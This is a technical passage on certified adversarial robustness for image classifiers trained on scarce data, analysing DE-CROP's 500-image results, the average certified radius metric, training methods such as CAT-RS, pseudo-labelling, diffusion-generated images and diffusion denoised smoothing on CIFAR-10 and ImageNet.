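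The third row has only upper limits because Salman and colleagues list the best result at each radius, which may come from a different denoiser each time. The 72% and 56% used for the fit appear to come from one denoiser at σ = 0.25, while the entries at radii of 0.50 and above come from others.

The means can be converted into vote shares for the median image. With the standard method on 500 images, the classifier labels about 25% of the noisy copies of that image correctly. *DE-CROP* raises this to about 59%, and the denoiser trained on all the data reaches 91%.

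### A sideways shift and a narrower spread

The two 500-image curves have the same spread, so *DE-CROP*'s generated samples and extra losses shift the curve toward larger radii. The means differ by 0.90, which at σ = 0.25 is a distance of about 0.23. The shift is visible in the published numbers without any fitting. *DE-CROP* scores 27.2%, 9.2% and 2.2% at radii 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, while the standard method scores 29.8%, 9.2% and 1.4% at radii 0, 0.25 and 0.50.

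Training on 500 images instead of 50,000 reduces the certified radius more at lower certified accuracies. The full-data curves have almost twice the spread, because their classifiers are extremely confident about many images. At 57.6% certified accuracy, the full-data denoiser's fitted curve gives a radius 0.23 larger than *DE-CROP*'s, and at 27.2% the difference is 0.44. Scarcity lowers confidence overall, and most of the images that had nearly unanimous votes no longer do. If the fit is right, *DE-CROP* keeps 80% of the full-data denoiser's certified accuracy at radius 0, 49% at 0.25, 24% at 0.50 and 9% at 0.75.

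The missing images may not account for all of this gap. Salman and colleagues reported the best denoiser from a search over three architectures and, for this objective, six learning-rate schedules, while Nayak and colleagues describe a single schedule. A search of the same size on 500 images might have found a better denoiser, but it would also have needed images for choosing among the candidates.

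A two-parameter fit to four points deserves limited trust. With 500 test images, sampling error could put the spread for either 500-image denoiser between about 1.1 and 1.5, so their exact agreement at 1.25 is partly luck. The gap between 1.25 and the full-data value of 2.3 is too large to come from sampling error.

The normal distribution also fits poorly at large radii. With 10,000 draws, certifying a radius of 0.75 allows at most 3 votes for other classes, and an image needs a true p_A of about 0.9996 to have an even chance of meeting that limit. With this included, the fit predicts 3 or 4 certified images out of 500 for *DE-CROP*, but the actual number was 11. A few test images are apparently much easier than the normal distribution allows. Below z = 0 the fit is extrapolation, because certified accuracy doesn't distinguish an image whose correct class gets 45% of the votes from one whose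 correct class gets none.

Finally, the curve describes a population. A sideways shift of 0.23 doesn't mean that every image gained 0.23, and some may have lost radius.

### Ten per cent at every radius

The classifier that Nayak and colleagues trained with noise on the same 500 images scored 10% at every radius. They interpret this to mean that the network behaves like a random baseline, "predicting each class with equal probability irrespective of the input".

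A flat line at 10% certified accuracy requires nearly unanimous votes on a tenth of the test images, which a constant prediction produces. If the network answers "frog" to everything, noise never changes the answer, and each frog in the test set gets the largest radius that the number of draws permits. Equal vote shares would instead give a certified accuracy of zero. Each class would win about 10% of the noisy copies, so no class would come near one half and the procedure would abstain on every image, even at radius 0.

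The two descriptions can both be true if "probability" refers to the network's output scores. On balanced training data, a network that has learned nothing about individual images does best by giving each class a score of about 0.1. But the scores are never exactly equal, and the vote uses only the highest one. If "frog" scores slightly higher than the other classes on every input, it wins every vote. A list of the predicted classes would confirm this, but *DE-CROP* gives only the percentages.

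A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust but useless, which makes it a good baseline. At radius 0.50, *DE-CROP*'s 9.2% is slightly below this baseline, and at 0.75 its 2.2% is far below. A certified accuracy under one divided by the number of classes shows very little about whether a classifier has learned anything that survives a change of that size. Results at moderate radii rarely fall that low with full data, but half of the published columns do with 1% of the data.

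### Why the average certified radius misleads

Many papers summarize the accuracy–radius curve in one number, the average certified radius, which equals the area under the curve and counts each error as a radius of zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, surveyed thirteen papers on smoothing from major conferences. Of the ten that customized the model and claimed the best results so far, seven based the claim on the average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

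Their main objection is that a constant classifier's average radius grows without bound as the number of draws increases, because nothing else limits its radius on the images it gets right. Their example has two equally common classes, σ = 1 and an error rate of 0.001. It compares a classifier that always gives the same answer with one that gets p_A = 0.9 on every image. Most people would call the second much better.

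| Noise draws | Average radius, constant answer | Average radius, p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking flips twice, and beyond 200 draws the constant classifier stays ahead.

The problem is worse for weak classifiers, because their average radius can be smaller than that of a classifier that always gives the same answer. With 10,000 draws at σ = 0.25, the radius can't exceed 0.80, so a constant answer, which is correct on 10% of CIFAR-10 images, has an average radius of 0.08. The fitted distribution gives an average of about 0.06 for the standard 500-image denoiser, so ranking by average radius would place a classifier that ignores its input above one that recognizes 30% of the images.

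A training method can also raise the average radius by improving on easy images. Sun and colleagues point out that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. To show that this matters in practice, they built a training method that favours easy images. After a warm-up, it discards the training images with low p_A, samples those with high p_A more often, and searches for noise that still makes the network misclassify them. It achieved the highest average radius on CIFAR-10 of the methods they compared. Someone with only 500 images can hardly spare the discarded images, since 20% to 50% of CIFAR-10 images have p_A below one half even after training on the full set.

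Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of p_A instead of the average. One classifier is then clearly better than another if, at every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it has more images with p_A above that threshold. On the published figures, *DE-CROP* passes this test against the standard denoiser, which it beats at all four radii, but fails it against a classifier that always gives the same answer.

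### Does the best noise level change?

With full data, the best choice of σ depends on the radius of interest, and low noise gives higher certified accuracy at small radii. Scarcity could change the radius at which higher noise becomes better, and there are arguments for a shift in either direction.

More noise lowers the vote share that a given radius requires. For radius 0.50, p_A must reach 0.977 at σ = 0.25 but only 0.841 at σ = 0.50. A classifier trained on few images rarely reaches a vote share of 0.977, so it has more to gain from the lower requirement. But heavier noise also hides more of the picture. The denoiser then has to fill in more from what it has learned about cats and lorries, and 500 images provide too little of that information.

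The fitted distributions roughly quantify the first argument. In Jeong and colleagues' results for noise-trained networks with full data, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.50 lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 11 points and narrows the spread by a quarter. Certified accuracy at radius 0.50 hardly changes, from 42.2% to 42.8%, so the loss is close to the fitted break-even point of almost 12 points. For *DE-CROP* on 500 images, the break-even loss is about 18 points, assuming the spread narrows by the same proportion. Doubling the noise would therefore improve certified accuracy at radius 0.50 unless accuracy on unaltered images fell from 57.6% to below about 39%.

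Nayak and colleagues compared four noise levels (σ) at a data budget of 1%, so their results show which of the four is best at each radius for that budget. The results can't show whether the best level changes with the budget, because they varied the budget only at σ = 0.50. Repeating the comparison at 10% and 100% would answer that question, but it would require training a new denoiser for each combination of noise level and budget.

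A practitioner would also have trouble choosing σ from the data. With 100 images set aside, a certified accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is as large as most differences in accuracy between neighbouring noise levels. Choosing σ in advance from the radius the application requires avoids the need to set images aside.

### Setting the robustness target image by image

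Ordinary noise training treats every image alike, whereas CAT-RS, a method from Jeong and colleagues, is less strict with hard images and stricter with easy ones. At each training step it makes four noisy copies of an image and uses the fraction that the network labels correctly as a crude estimate of p_A. It then draws a random number K, the count of successes in four trials with that probability, and trains only on the K copies with the smallest loss (or on one, if K is zero). When K is four, it also searches around each of the four noise patterns for a slightly different one that moves the prediction furthest from a target, and adds a second loss for the worst case it finds.

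If the network labels two of an image's four noisy copies correctly, the image has a one in sixteen chance of receiving the extra loss at that step, and if it labels all four correctly, the image always receives it. Jeong and colleagues argue that forcing the network to label every noisy copy of a hard image correctly makes it memorize noise, while random noise causes too few errors on an easy image for the network to learn from.

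On the full CIFAR-10 training set at σ = 0.25, CAT-RS raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 25.1% to 48.2%, while accuracy on unaltered images was almost unchanged at 76.3%. The fitted mean rises from 1.65 to about 2.9 and the fitted spread from 2.3 to about 4.1. CAT-RS widens the distribution that scarcity narrows, so it looks like a natural remedy.

Part of the improvement from CAT-RS comes from comparing it with a weak baseline. When Sun and colleagues gave ordinary noise training four noisy copies per image, as in CAT-RS, it reached 81.3% on unaltered images and 32.4% at radius 0.75. Compared with this stronger baseline, CAT-RS loses 5 points of accuracy in exchange for its gains at large radii. Sun and colleagues also found that, at σ = 0.5, images with p_A above one half influenced the weights on average 0.45 times as much as other images in ordinary noise training, and 4.28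 times as much in CAT-RS.

The main experiments of Jeong and colleagues include no test with a reduced training set, and the method may not carry over unchanged because it measures difficulty on the training images. A network that has memorized 500 images labels nearly all their noisy copies correctly, so nearly every image would count as easy and receive the worst-case loss, including those whose class the network can't recognize in new pictures. The soft target may also be unreliable. By default it comes from another network trained with noise on the same images, and with 500 images that network may be the one that collapsed to 10%. Jeong and colleagues also describe a simpler target that needs no second network.

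### Choosing the noise for each input

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* adapts the noise level instead of the training target. A classifier can recognize some images under heavy noise and certify a large radius for them, but it recognizes others only under light noise. The method therefore uses two smoothed networks. One selects σ for each input from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and the other classifies the input with that σ.

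An attacker might try to change the selected σ as well as the class, so the certificate has to cover both. The selecting network is smoothed too, which gives a radius within which its choice can't change. The final radius is the smaller of the selector's and the classifier's, and the permitted error rate is split between the two. The researchers estimated the certified radius of each training image at all three noise levels, using 100 draws, and trained the selector to favor the levels with larger radii.

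Choosing the noise per input lets one system cover a wide range of radii. On CIFAR-10, the version with a fine-tuned classifier had 70.5% accuracy on unaltered images and certified 6.7% at radius 2.0, while a fixed σ of 1.0 without fine-tuning gave 48.0% and 4.9%. At small and middle radii, however, the per-input version was somewhat worse than a fixed σ of 0.5 (45.3% against 49.5% at radius 0.50), even though the fixed system had no fine-tuning. Choosing the noise per input therefore helps mainly when one doesn't know in advance which radius will matter.

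The paper reports that the selector can be trained with up to 80% less data with little loss in performance. But a fifth of CIFAR-10 is still 10,000 images, and the diffusion model and large classifier that recognize the objects had already had ample training, so the result is not evidence about scarcity in the sense of *DE-CROP*. If only 500 images were available to train everything, the selector would add a second network whose votes might be too close to certify, and its small radius would limit the final radius.

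### Weak classifiers need more noise draws

Extra draws can't raise p_A, but too few can leave most or all of a weak classifier's radius uncertified. If the right class wins 55 of 100 noisy copies, the procedure abstains because a fair coin could easily have given the same result. With 550 out of 1,000, it certifies a radius of practically zero. The table shows how much of the true radius a given number of draws certifies when the observed share of votes equals p_A exactly, at an error rate of 0.001.

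| p_A | True radius at σ = 0.25 | 100 draws | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.03 | abstains | 1% | 69% | 90% |
| 0.60 | 0.06 | abstains | 51% | 84% | 95% |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 59% | 87% | 96% | 99% |

With 100 draws, the procedure abstains unless at least 66 copies agree. According to the fitted distributions, the full-data noise-trained network would then lose about 8% of the images it can certify at radius 0. The standard 500-image denoiser would lose about a third, because so many of its correct votes are close. Seferis and colleagues found that a large cut in the number of draws reduces the average radius by only about a fifth, but that average comes mostly from images classified with confidence, so the finding is a poor guide for classifiers trained on few images.

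Voráček's adaptive procedure is a better way to use fewer draws. It updates its confidence interval as the votes come in and stops once it can decide whether the image is robust at the chosen radius. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, it needed 531 draws on average, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method and the standard 100,000.

The number of draws saved depends on how far p_A lies from the required value. By a standard approximation, an ideal test of this kind needs about 20 draws to establish that a p_A of 0.90 exceeds one half, and about 1,400 for a p_A of 0.55. Close votes still need many draws, but Voráček's procedure allows one to keep drawing as needed, because its intervals hold simultaneously for every number of draws. In the standard method, a single test uses up the whole allowed error probability, so if 10,000 draws turn out to be too few, adding more and testing again would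 invalidate the guarantee.

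## Can unlabelled or generated images replace the missing ones?

More images can give a classifier new information about what cats look like, which a better noise level or more noise draws cannot. The extra images don't have to be labelled photographs. Unlabelled images are often cheap to collect, and a generative model can produce any number of synthetic ones. Researchers have used both kinds to raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by roughly 5 to 9 points, but they started with all 50,000 labelled images.

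### Training on guessed labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, adapted an old method called self-training. Their version has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled images. Its guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a robust classifier on all the images, using pseudo-labels where there are no real ones.

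The classifier in step 1 only has to be accurate, which usually takes fewer labels than being robust. For certification by smoothing, the loss in step 3 adds two penalties. One is for giving the unaltered image the wrong label. The other is for any difference between the class probabilities the network assigns to the image and to a noisy copy, and this penalty doesn't use the label.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, independently arrived at nearly the same method. They point to a well-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 87% accuracy on unaltered images and 46% under attack. Of its 54% error under attack, 13 points come from images it gets wrong even when unaltered. The other 41 come from predictions that change when an attacker alters the image, and a network can learn from unlabelled images to keep its predictions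 stable.

### Many images, few labels

Both groups proved that this works in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, where one labelled example is enough for accuracy but robustness takes on the order of ε²√d. Uesato and colleagues showed that one labelled example plus on the order of ε²√d unlabelled ones gives a robust error of at most 1%. In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, a classifier built from one labelled example will almost certainly label four unlabelled ones correctly. If so, averaging those four gives a classifier as robust as one built from four labelled examples.

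Carmon and colleagues studied a harder version, in which the first classifier may mislabel up to a third of inputs. Their guarantee for unlabelled examples requires 72 times as many as their guarantee for labelled ones, but this factor does not depend on the dimension.

A rough calculation shows why poor pseudo-labels are tolerable here. Suppose a share q of them is right. Each correctly labelled example contributes the class centre θ to the average and each mislabelled one contributes −θ, so the average is centred on (2q − 1)θ. The noise averages out as before. To recover the original signal-to-noise ratio, the learner needs 1/(2q − 1)² times as many examples. That is 1.6 times as many when 90% of the pseudo-labels are right, 4 times as many at 75%, and 36 times as many at 58%, the lowest share that the proof by Carmon and colleagues allows.

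Irrelevant images do more damage. Carmon and colleagues also considered unlabelled data in which only a fraction of the examples belong to either class and the rest are noise. If a tenth are relevant, the learner needs ten times as many relevant examples as it would without the noise, and so a hundred times as many examples in total.

### Half a million unlabelled photographs

CIFAR-10 is a labelled part of a larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. Carmon and colleagues used an image classifier to pick 500,000 more images from that collection that resembled CIFAR-10, and trained a model on these and the 50,000 labelled images. They certified the model by smoothing at σ = 0.25 with 10,000 noise draws and an error rate of 0.001. Its certified ℓ2 accuracy was about 5 points higher than with the labelled images alone, and 10 points higher than the best earlier results.

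An ℓ2 certificate also implies an ℓ∞ certificate with a smaller radius. On this measure, the smoothed classifier matched the best certified ℓ∞ accuracy of the time, and its accuracy on unaltered images was over 16 points higher.

The extra images improve robustness only when the training is robust. With the same 500,000 images, ordinary self-training reached 96.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under an ℓ∞ attack of 8 brightness levels. Robust self-training, which used adversarial training, reached 89.7% on unaltered images and 62.5% under the attack.

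Five points is a modest gain from eleven times as many images. By the rule of 5 points per doubling, the same number of real labelled images would add about 17. The rule comes from 1-Lipschitz networks trained on at most 50,000 images, so it may not hold here, but the shortfall is large. Missing labels are probably not the main reason. Carmon and colleagues also trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, using 73,000 labelled images and 531,000 whose labels they had removed. The unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring their true labels added at most 1 more. On CIFAR-10, the selected pictures may have been less useful than real CIFAR-10 images, or the network may have been too small to benefit fully.

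### When labels are scarce as well

With 50,000 labels, the classifier that produces the pseudo-labels is very good. Uesato and colleagues kept far fewer labels, 4,000 for CIFAR-10 (8% of the training set) and 1,000 for SVHN. For CIFAR-10, they also used up to 32,000 other images without labels. The table gives accuracy under a 20-step attack.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| The few labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
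| The same, plus unlabelled images | 54.1% | 84.4% |
| All images with their true labels | 55.5% | 86.2% |

Without labels, the images provide more than nine tenths of the gain they provide with labels. This is the best reason to think that self-training can work with a small fraction of the labels, but the gain is in robustness to an attack rather than certified robustness, and Uesato and colleagues found another attack to be much stronger. They also set aside 10,000 training images for validation, which someone with only 4,000 labels could not do.

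Below some number of labels, the method must break down. In the Gaussian model, wrong pseudo-labels only shrink the average towards zero, and more examples make up for that. But a classifier's mistakes on photographs follow patterns. If the classifier that assigns the pseudo-labels calls most deer in open fields "horse", the robust classifier learns to do the same, even under noise. The certificate then covers a wrong prediction, and adding more unlabelled deer makes the problem worse. If only 60% of the pseudo-labels are right, a network that reproduces them cannot have a certified accuracy above 60% at any radius.

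This limits how far the certified results of Carmon and colleagues apply to someone with 500 labels, because their pseudo-labels came from classifiers trained on 50,000 or more. A client who has a provider's finished classifier, as in *DE-CROP*, does not face this limit. The classifier's labels for new images are already about as accurate as they will get, and training a denoiser uses those labels anyway, so unlabelled images of the right kind would directly relieve the shortage.

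However, images of the right kind may be hard to find. A hospital with 500 scans of a rare disease may have 100,000 unlabelled scans in its archive, nearly all of them from patients without the disease. Training on these scans can help a classifier give stable predictions on healthy tissue, but it adds little information about the disease, which is the class the classifier most needs to learn.

### Images from a diffusion model

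Generated images avoid the need for an archive. A diffusion model produces a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps. If the model is class-conditional, the user chooses the class, so each image comes with a label. Such images had already improved adversarial training when Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues tried them with deterministic certificates in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023). They reused the CIFAR-10 images that Wang and colleagues had generated for *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023).

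They tested four kinds of network with a controlled Lipschitz constant, two built for ℓ2 certificates (LOT and GloroNet) and two for ℓ∞ certificates (ℓ∞-dist Net and SortNet). An epoch still had 50,000 images, but 70% of them were generated. The table gives certified accuracy after the longest training they tried for each network. The ℓ2 radius is 36/255, or about 0.14. The ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, which allows each pixel value to change by up to 8 brightness levels.

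| Network | Norm | Real images only | + 1 million generated | + 5 million | + 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, large | ℓ2 | 64.4% | 68.9% | 69.1% | 69.0% |
| GloroNet, large | ℓ2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞ | 34.0% | 37.5% | 37.2% | 37.0% |
| SortNet with dropout | ℓ∞ | 39.1% | 40.7% | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| SortNet without dropout | ℓ∞ | 36.5% | 41.8% | 41.5% | 41.8% |

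The best results, 69.05% for ℓ2 and 41.78% for ℓ∞, were records for deterministic certificates at the time. The largest gain, 5.28 points, is for SortNet without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to limit overfitting. This figure slightly overstates the benefit of generated images, because anyone with only real images would use dropout. The gain is about 2 points over the best SortNet that Altstidl and colleagues trained on real images, which reached 39.72%.

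Ten million generated images did no better than one million. Altstidl and colleagues warn that changing the random seed or learning-rate schedule can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, and nearly all the differences between the three amounts of generated data are smaller than that. In the shortest LOT runs, which lasted 200 epochs, the network processed only 7 million generated images in total, so it could not have seen all 10 million.

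Training time mattered more than the number of generated images. Training the large LOT network for 600 epochs instead of 200 left its certified accuracy at about 64.5% with real images alone, but raised it from about 67.5% to 69% when generated images were added. This fits Prach and Lampert's expectation that extra computation helps more when there are more images.

### Why do generated images help?

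Altstidl and colleagues attribute the gain to less overfitting. They found that the larger a network's generalization gap in ordinary accuracy without generated images, the more certified accuracy it gained from adding them. For example, without generated images, removing dropout from SortNet widened its gap from 4 to 13 points after 3,000 epochs and lowered its certified accuracy by 2 points. With generated images, the version without dropout had slightly higher certified accuracy. The generated images removed most of the gap in every network, whether there were 1, 5 or 10 million of them, which would explain why the larger amounts gave no further gain.

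The images improved the two best networks in different ways. LOT classified more test images correctly, with about the same certified radii as before. SortNet's accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed, but its radii grew.

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, give nearly the opposite explanation. They think Lipschitz networks underfit, because the constraint leaves them little capacity and they use much of it to memorize unusual images and images close to a class boundary. Generated images are easier on average, so they think adding them leaves more capacity for a robust boundary between typical cases. As evidence, they report that training accuracy rises faster on generated images.

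They varied the mix of real and generated images in each training batch and measured certified accuracy at radius 36/255:

| Real to generated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1 : 2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| 1 : 3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |

A network trained only on generated images does much better than one trained only on real ones. Altstidl and colleagues found the same with LOT and ℓ∞-dist Net. Both explanations fit this result, since the generated images are easier and there are far more of them. The drop from 78.1% to 75.4% when the real images are removed is harder to explain by easiness alone, because a batch of only generated images should be the easiest. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting.

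If generated images relieve a shortage of capacity, networks that underfit should benefit most. Altstidl and colleagues instead found larger gains in networks that overfit, which suggests a shortage of data. Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz networks were certified robust on 93% of their training images but 62% of the test images, which also suggests a shortage of data. However, Hu and colleagues used a different network, and both shortages may affect it. Training it on 50,000 generated images in place of the 50,000 real ones would separate the two causes, because the images would be easier but no more numerous.

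Easier images could help a network with too little capacity, but a network trained on 500 images has more than enough. It needs more variety in its training images, which is what a generator trained on 500 images is least able to provide.

### How far the gains extend with full data

Prach and Lampert extended their scaling curves beyond the 50,000 real CIFAR-10 images by adding up to 1 million of the same generated images. They trained for 3,000 epochs at every size, so larger sets also required more computation. Certified accuracy kept rising at first. The gains eventually faded for their 1-Lipschitz networks, but the estimated accuracy of the smoothed classifier continued to scale well.

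They suggest two reasons for the fading: the networks stayed the same size, and generated images may be of lower quality than real ones. The result of Hu and colleagues supports the first explanation. Their 78.1% came from a larger network with eight additional fully connected layers, a better generator and a higher proportion of generated images. Even so, generated images help much less than real ones. Adding 1 million real images to 50,000 is 4.4 doublings, which would add about 22 points by the 5-point rule. Altstidl and colleagues gained 4.5 points with the large LOT network, about as much as one doubling of the real set would add, and Hu and colleagues gained 8.9, about as much as two doublings.

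Training with generated images has since become standard. Brau and colleagues list BRONet (2025) and LipNeXt (2026) among the certified models trained this way. LipNeXt is a design for Lipschitz networks with up to billions of parameters. Brau and colleagues also write that certified accuracy rises steadily with the number of generated images, citing a later version of the study by Altstidl and colleagues, but the 2023 results above show no such rise between 1 and 10 million images. In adversarial training, the best CIFAR-10 result Brau and colleagues report is 74% accuracy under attack, from a network trained on 300 million generated images.

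### The generators learned from the full training set

All these generators were trained on the full training set. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and Hu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the complete training set of each benchmark. The results therefore show how to get more out of 50,000 images, but they are not evidence about what someone with 500 images can achieve.

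A diffusion model trained on 500 images may produce little besides copies of them. It is trained to recover the original image from a noisy one. If only the training images count, the best answer is a weighted average of them, with each image's weight proportional to exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is its distance from the noisy input and σ is the noise level. By the earlier estimate, a typical CIFAR-10 image is roughly 9 from its nearest neighbour among 50,000 images, and therefore about 10.6 among 500. Even at σ = 2, eight times the noise in most of the certification experiments, that neighbour typically gets less than a millionth of the original's weight. The best answer is then almost exactly the original image, and a model that always gave it would end every generation at a training image.

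The same calculation applies to 50,000 images, but diffusion models still produce new pictures because the network only approximates the ideal answer, blending features from many images. With 500 images, a network of the same size has a hundredth as many to memorize, so it should come closer to the ideal answer and produce more copies, which are no more useful than repeats of the original images. Stopping the training early or using a smaller network would reduce copying, but would probably make the pictures blurrier or less recognizable.

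Generated images still help when there are fewer real images per class. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, and Hu and colleagues found that generated images raised certified accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-100 and 9 on CIFAR-10. But the CIFAR-100 generator still had 50,000 images to learn from, and many classes share features such as fur, wheels and backgrounds. Hu and colleagues report that generated images failed to match the requested class more often on CIFAR-100, and that such wrong labels can harm robust training. They discarded the fifth of the generated images whose labels were least plausible according to another classifier, which added about 1 point on CIFAR-100 and less than half a point on CIFAR-10.

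If a generator trained on 500 images brought the same 4.5 to 9 points as one trained on 50,000, which is an optimistic assumption, the projected certified accuracy of a 1-Lipschitz network would rise from 29% to between 34% and 38%. That is still far below the 62% that the full training set gives without any generated images. If the generator mostly copies its training images, the gain will be close to zero.

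### Bringing in information from elsewhere

The objection is no longer convincing when the generator has learned from data that the user lacks. In the commercial setting of *DE-CROP*, the provider could train a generator on the private images and send clients a million generated ones. Since networks trained on generated images alone did better than networks trained on the real set, clients might lose little by not having the real images. Before sending the generated images, the provider would have to check that none were copies of the private ones.

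Someone without a provider could start from a generator trained on a large public collection and adapt it to the 500 images at hand. The generator would already have learned how fur, shadows and backgrounds vary, and would need the 500 images only to learn which of these variations belong to the task. The experiment by Carmon and colleagues indirectly supports this, because their 500,000 unlabelled pictures also came from a broader public collection and raised certified accuracy by 5 points. However, those were real photographs, which they chose for their resemblance to CIFAR-10 and labelled with a classifier trained on all 50,000 labels.

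Hu and colleagues discarded implausible images using a classifier pretrained on 940 million pictures, so this filter also brought in outside knowledge. It made only a small difference when the generator was trained on the full set. It might matter more for a generator trained on 500 images, because more of the generated images would be wrong.

A public generator can help more if its training data included images like those in the user's classes. Cats and lorries are common in public photographs, but a new factory defect may not appear in any public collection. In that case, the only information about the defect is in the factory's five photographs.

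## Does a model pretrained on large data remove the problem?

A diffusion model can supply extra training images, but it can also serve as the denoiser in denoised smoothing, because it has learned to remove noise. Someone with few images can therefore put a pretrained diffusion model in front of a pretrained classifier and train nothing. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues did this in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023) and set new records for certified accuracy at small radii. Whether this would help someone with 500 images depends on what data the two models were trained on.

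### Matching the noise to a diffusion step

A diffusion model learns from images at many noise levels, numbered by a step t. At step t, the training program multiplies the clean image by √α_t and adds Gaussian noise with variance 1 − α_t. As t increases, α_t falls from nearly 1, where the image is almost clean, to nearly 0, where it is almost all noise. The model learns to estimate the clean image from the noisy image and t.

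Randomized smoothing also adds Gaussian noise, with variance σ², but it doesn't shrink the image first. Multiplying its noisy copies by √α_t gives the kind of input the diffusion model expects, provided that σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t. Diffusion denoised smoothing, as Carlini and colleagues call their method, handles each noisy copy in four steps:

1. Find the step t whose α_t satisfies this equation.
2. Multiply the noisy copy by √α_t.
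3. Run the diffusion model once and take its estimate of the clean image.
4. Give this estimate to the classifier and count the answer as one vote.

When σ = 0.25, the noise level becomes 0.5 for a diffusion model, because these models usually work with pixel values from −1 to 1, twice the range used for certified radii. The matching step has α_t = 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, and the program multiplies the noisy copy by √0.8, or about 0.89. The radius formula stays the same.

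To generate a picture, a diffusion model normally repeats step 3 many times, mixing some fresh noise into each estimate before the next run. This produces sharp details that may have nothing to do with the original. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers recognize the blurry estimate from a single run more reliably. A more recent procedure that repeats the denoising without fresh noise did better still, especially under heavy noise, but it takes 35 runs of the diffusion model for every noisy copy.

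### Certified accuracy with no training at all

Carlini and colleagues tested two classifiers on CIFAR-10, each applied after the same diffusion model. The first was a Wide-ResNet, a type of convolutional network, and was trained only on CIFAR-10. The second was a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. It was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million photographs, and then trained on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned each classifier on denoised CIFAR-10 images. The table gives certified accuracy in % at σ = 0.25, except for the last column, which uses σ = 0.50.

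| Classifier | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 83.8 | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 85.9 | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| ViT | 88.1 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | 91.2 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

*DE-CROP* trained its denoiser on 500 images and reached 27.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.25 and 2.2% at 0.75. The method in the first row reaches 70.6% and 40.0% with no new training, and its classifier was also trained only on CIFAR-10. A client who could get a suitable diffusion model from the provider would have no reason to train a denoiser on 500 images.

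On ImageNet, the method reached 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier methods and 33% for the denoiser of Salman and colleagues. It also used a much stronger classifier than Salman and colleagues did, so the better denoiser accounts for only part of the gain.

### What had the two models already seen?

The diffusion model in the CIFAR-10 experiments learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. "Pretrained" here means that someone else had already trained it on the full target training set. The ImageNet experiments similarly used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

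Only the classifiers used outside images, which made little difference on CIFAR-10. Without fine-tuning, the ViT certifies 6 points more than the Wide-ResNet at radius 0.25. After fine-tuning, the advantage shrinks to less than 3 points, and the Wide-ResNet is slightly ahead at radius 0.75. Almost all of the improvement over earlier denoisers therefore came from using the same 50,000 images better.

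Part of this better use is easy to copy. Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and measured how accurately the ViT classified the denoised images. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% when the diffusion model had trained on that noise level alone, 68.1% with three levels, and 72.3% with the full range. Training at other noise levels evidently teaches the model something about the images that helps at this one. In *DE-CROP*, Nayak and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level, so a client with 500 images could try a wider range without collecting more data. Whether the gain would hold with so few images is an open question.

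### When the denoiser invents an object

At high noise levels, a diffusion model may turn a noisy image of a dog into a clean image of something else, which researchers call hallucination. This hurts most at large radii, which require heavy noise. On ImageNet at radius 3.0, Carlini and colleagues reached 13.1% certified accuracy, while the best classifier trained on noisy images reached 23.4%.

Fine-tuning on denoised images does not fully solve this, because some of those images no longer show the object in their label. If the denoiser has turned a dog into a cushion, ordinary fine-tuning teaches the classifier to call cushions dogs. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* describes a method called FT-CADIS that leaves such images out. For each training image, it adds noise and denoises several times (four on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet) and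 checks which results the classifier still labels correctly. Training then uses two losses:

- The first rewards the correct label, but only on the denoised images that passed the check. If none passed, it uses the one with the highest score for the correct class.
- The second applies only when all of them passed. Like the extra loss in CAT-RS, it searches near each denoised image and trains on the worst case it finds.

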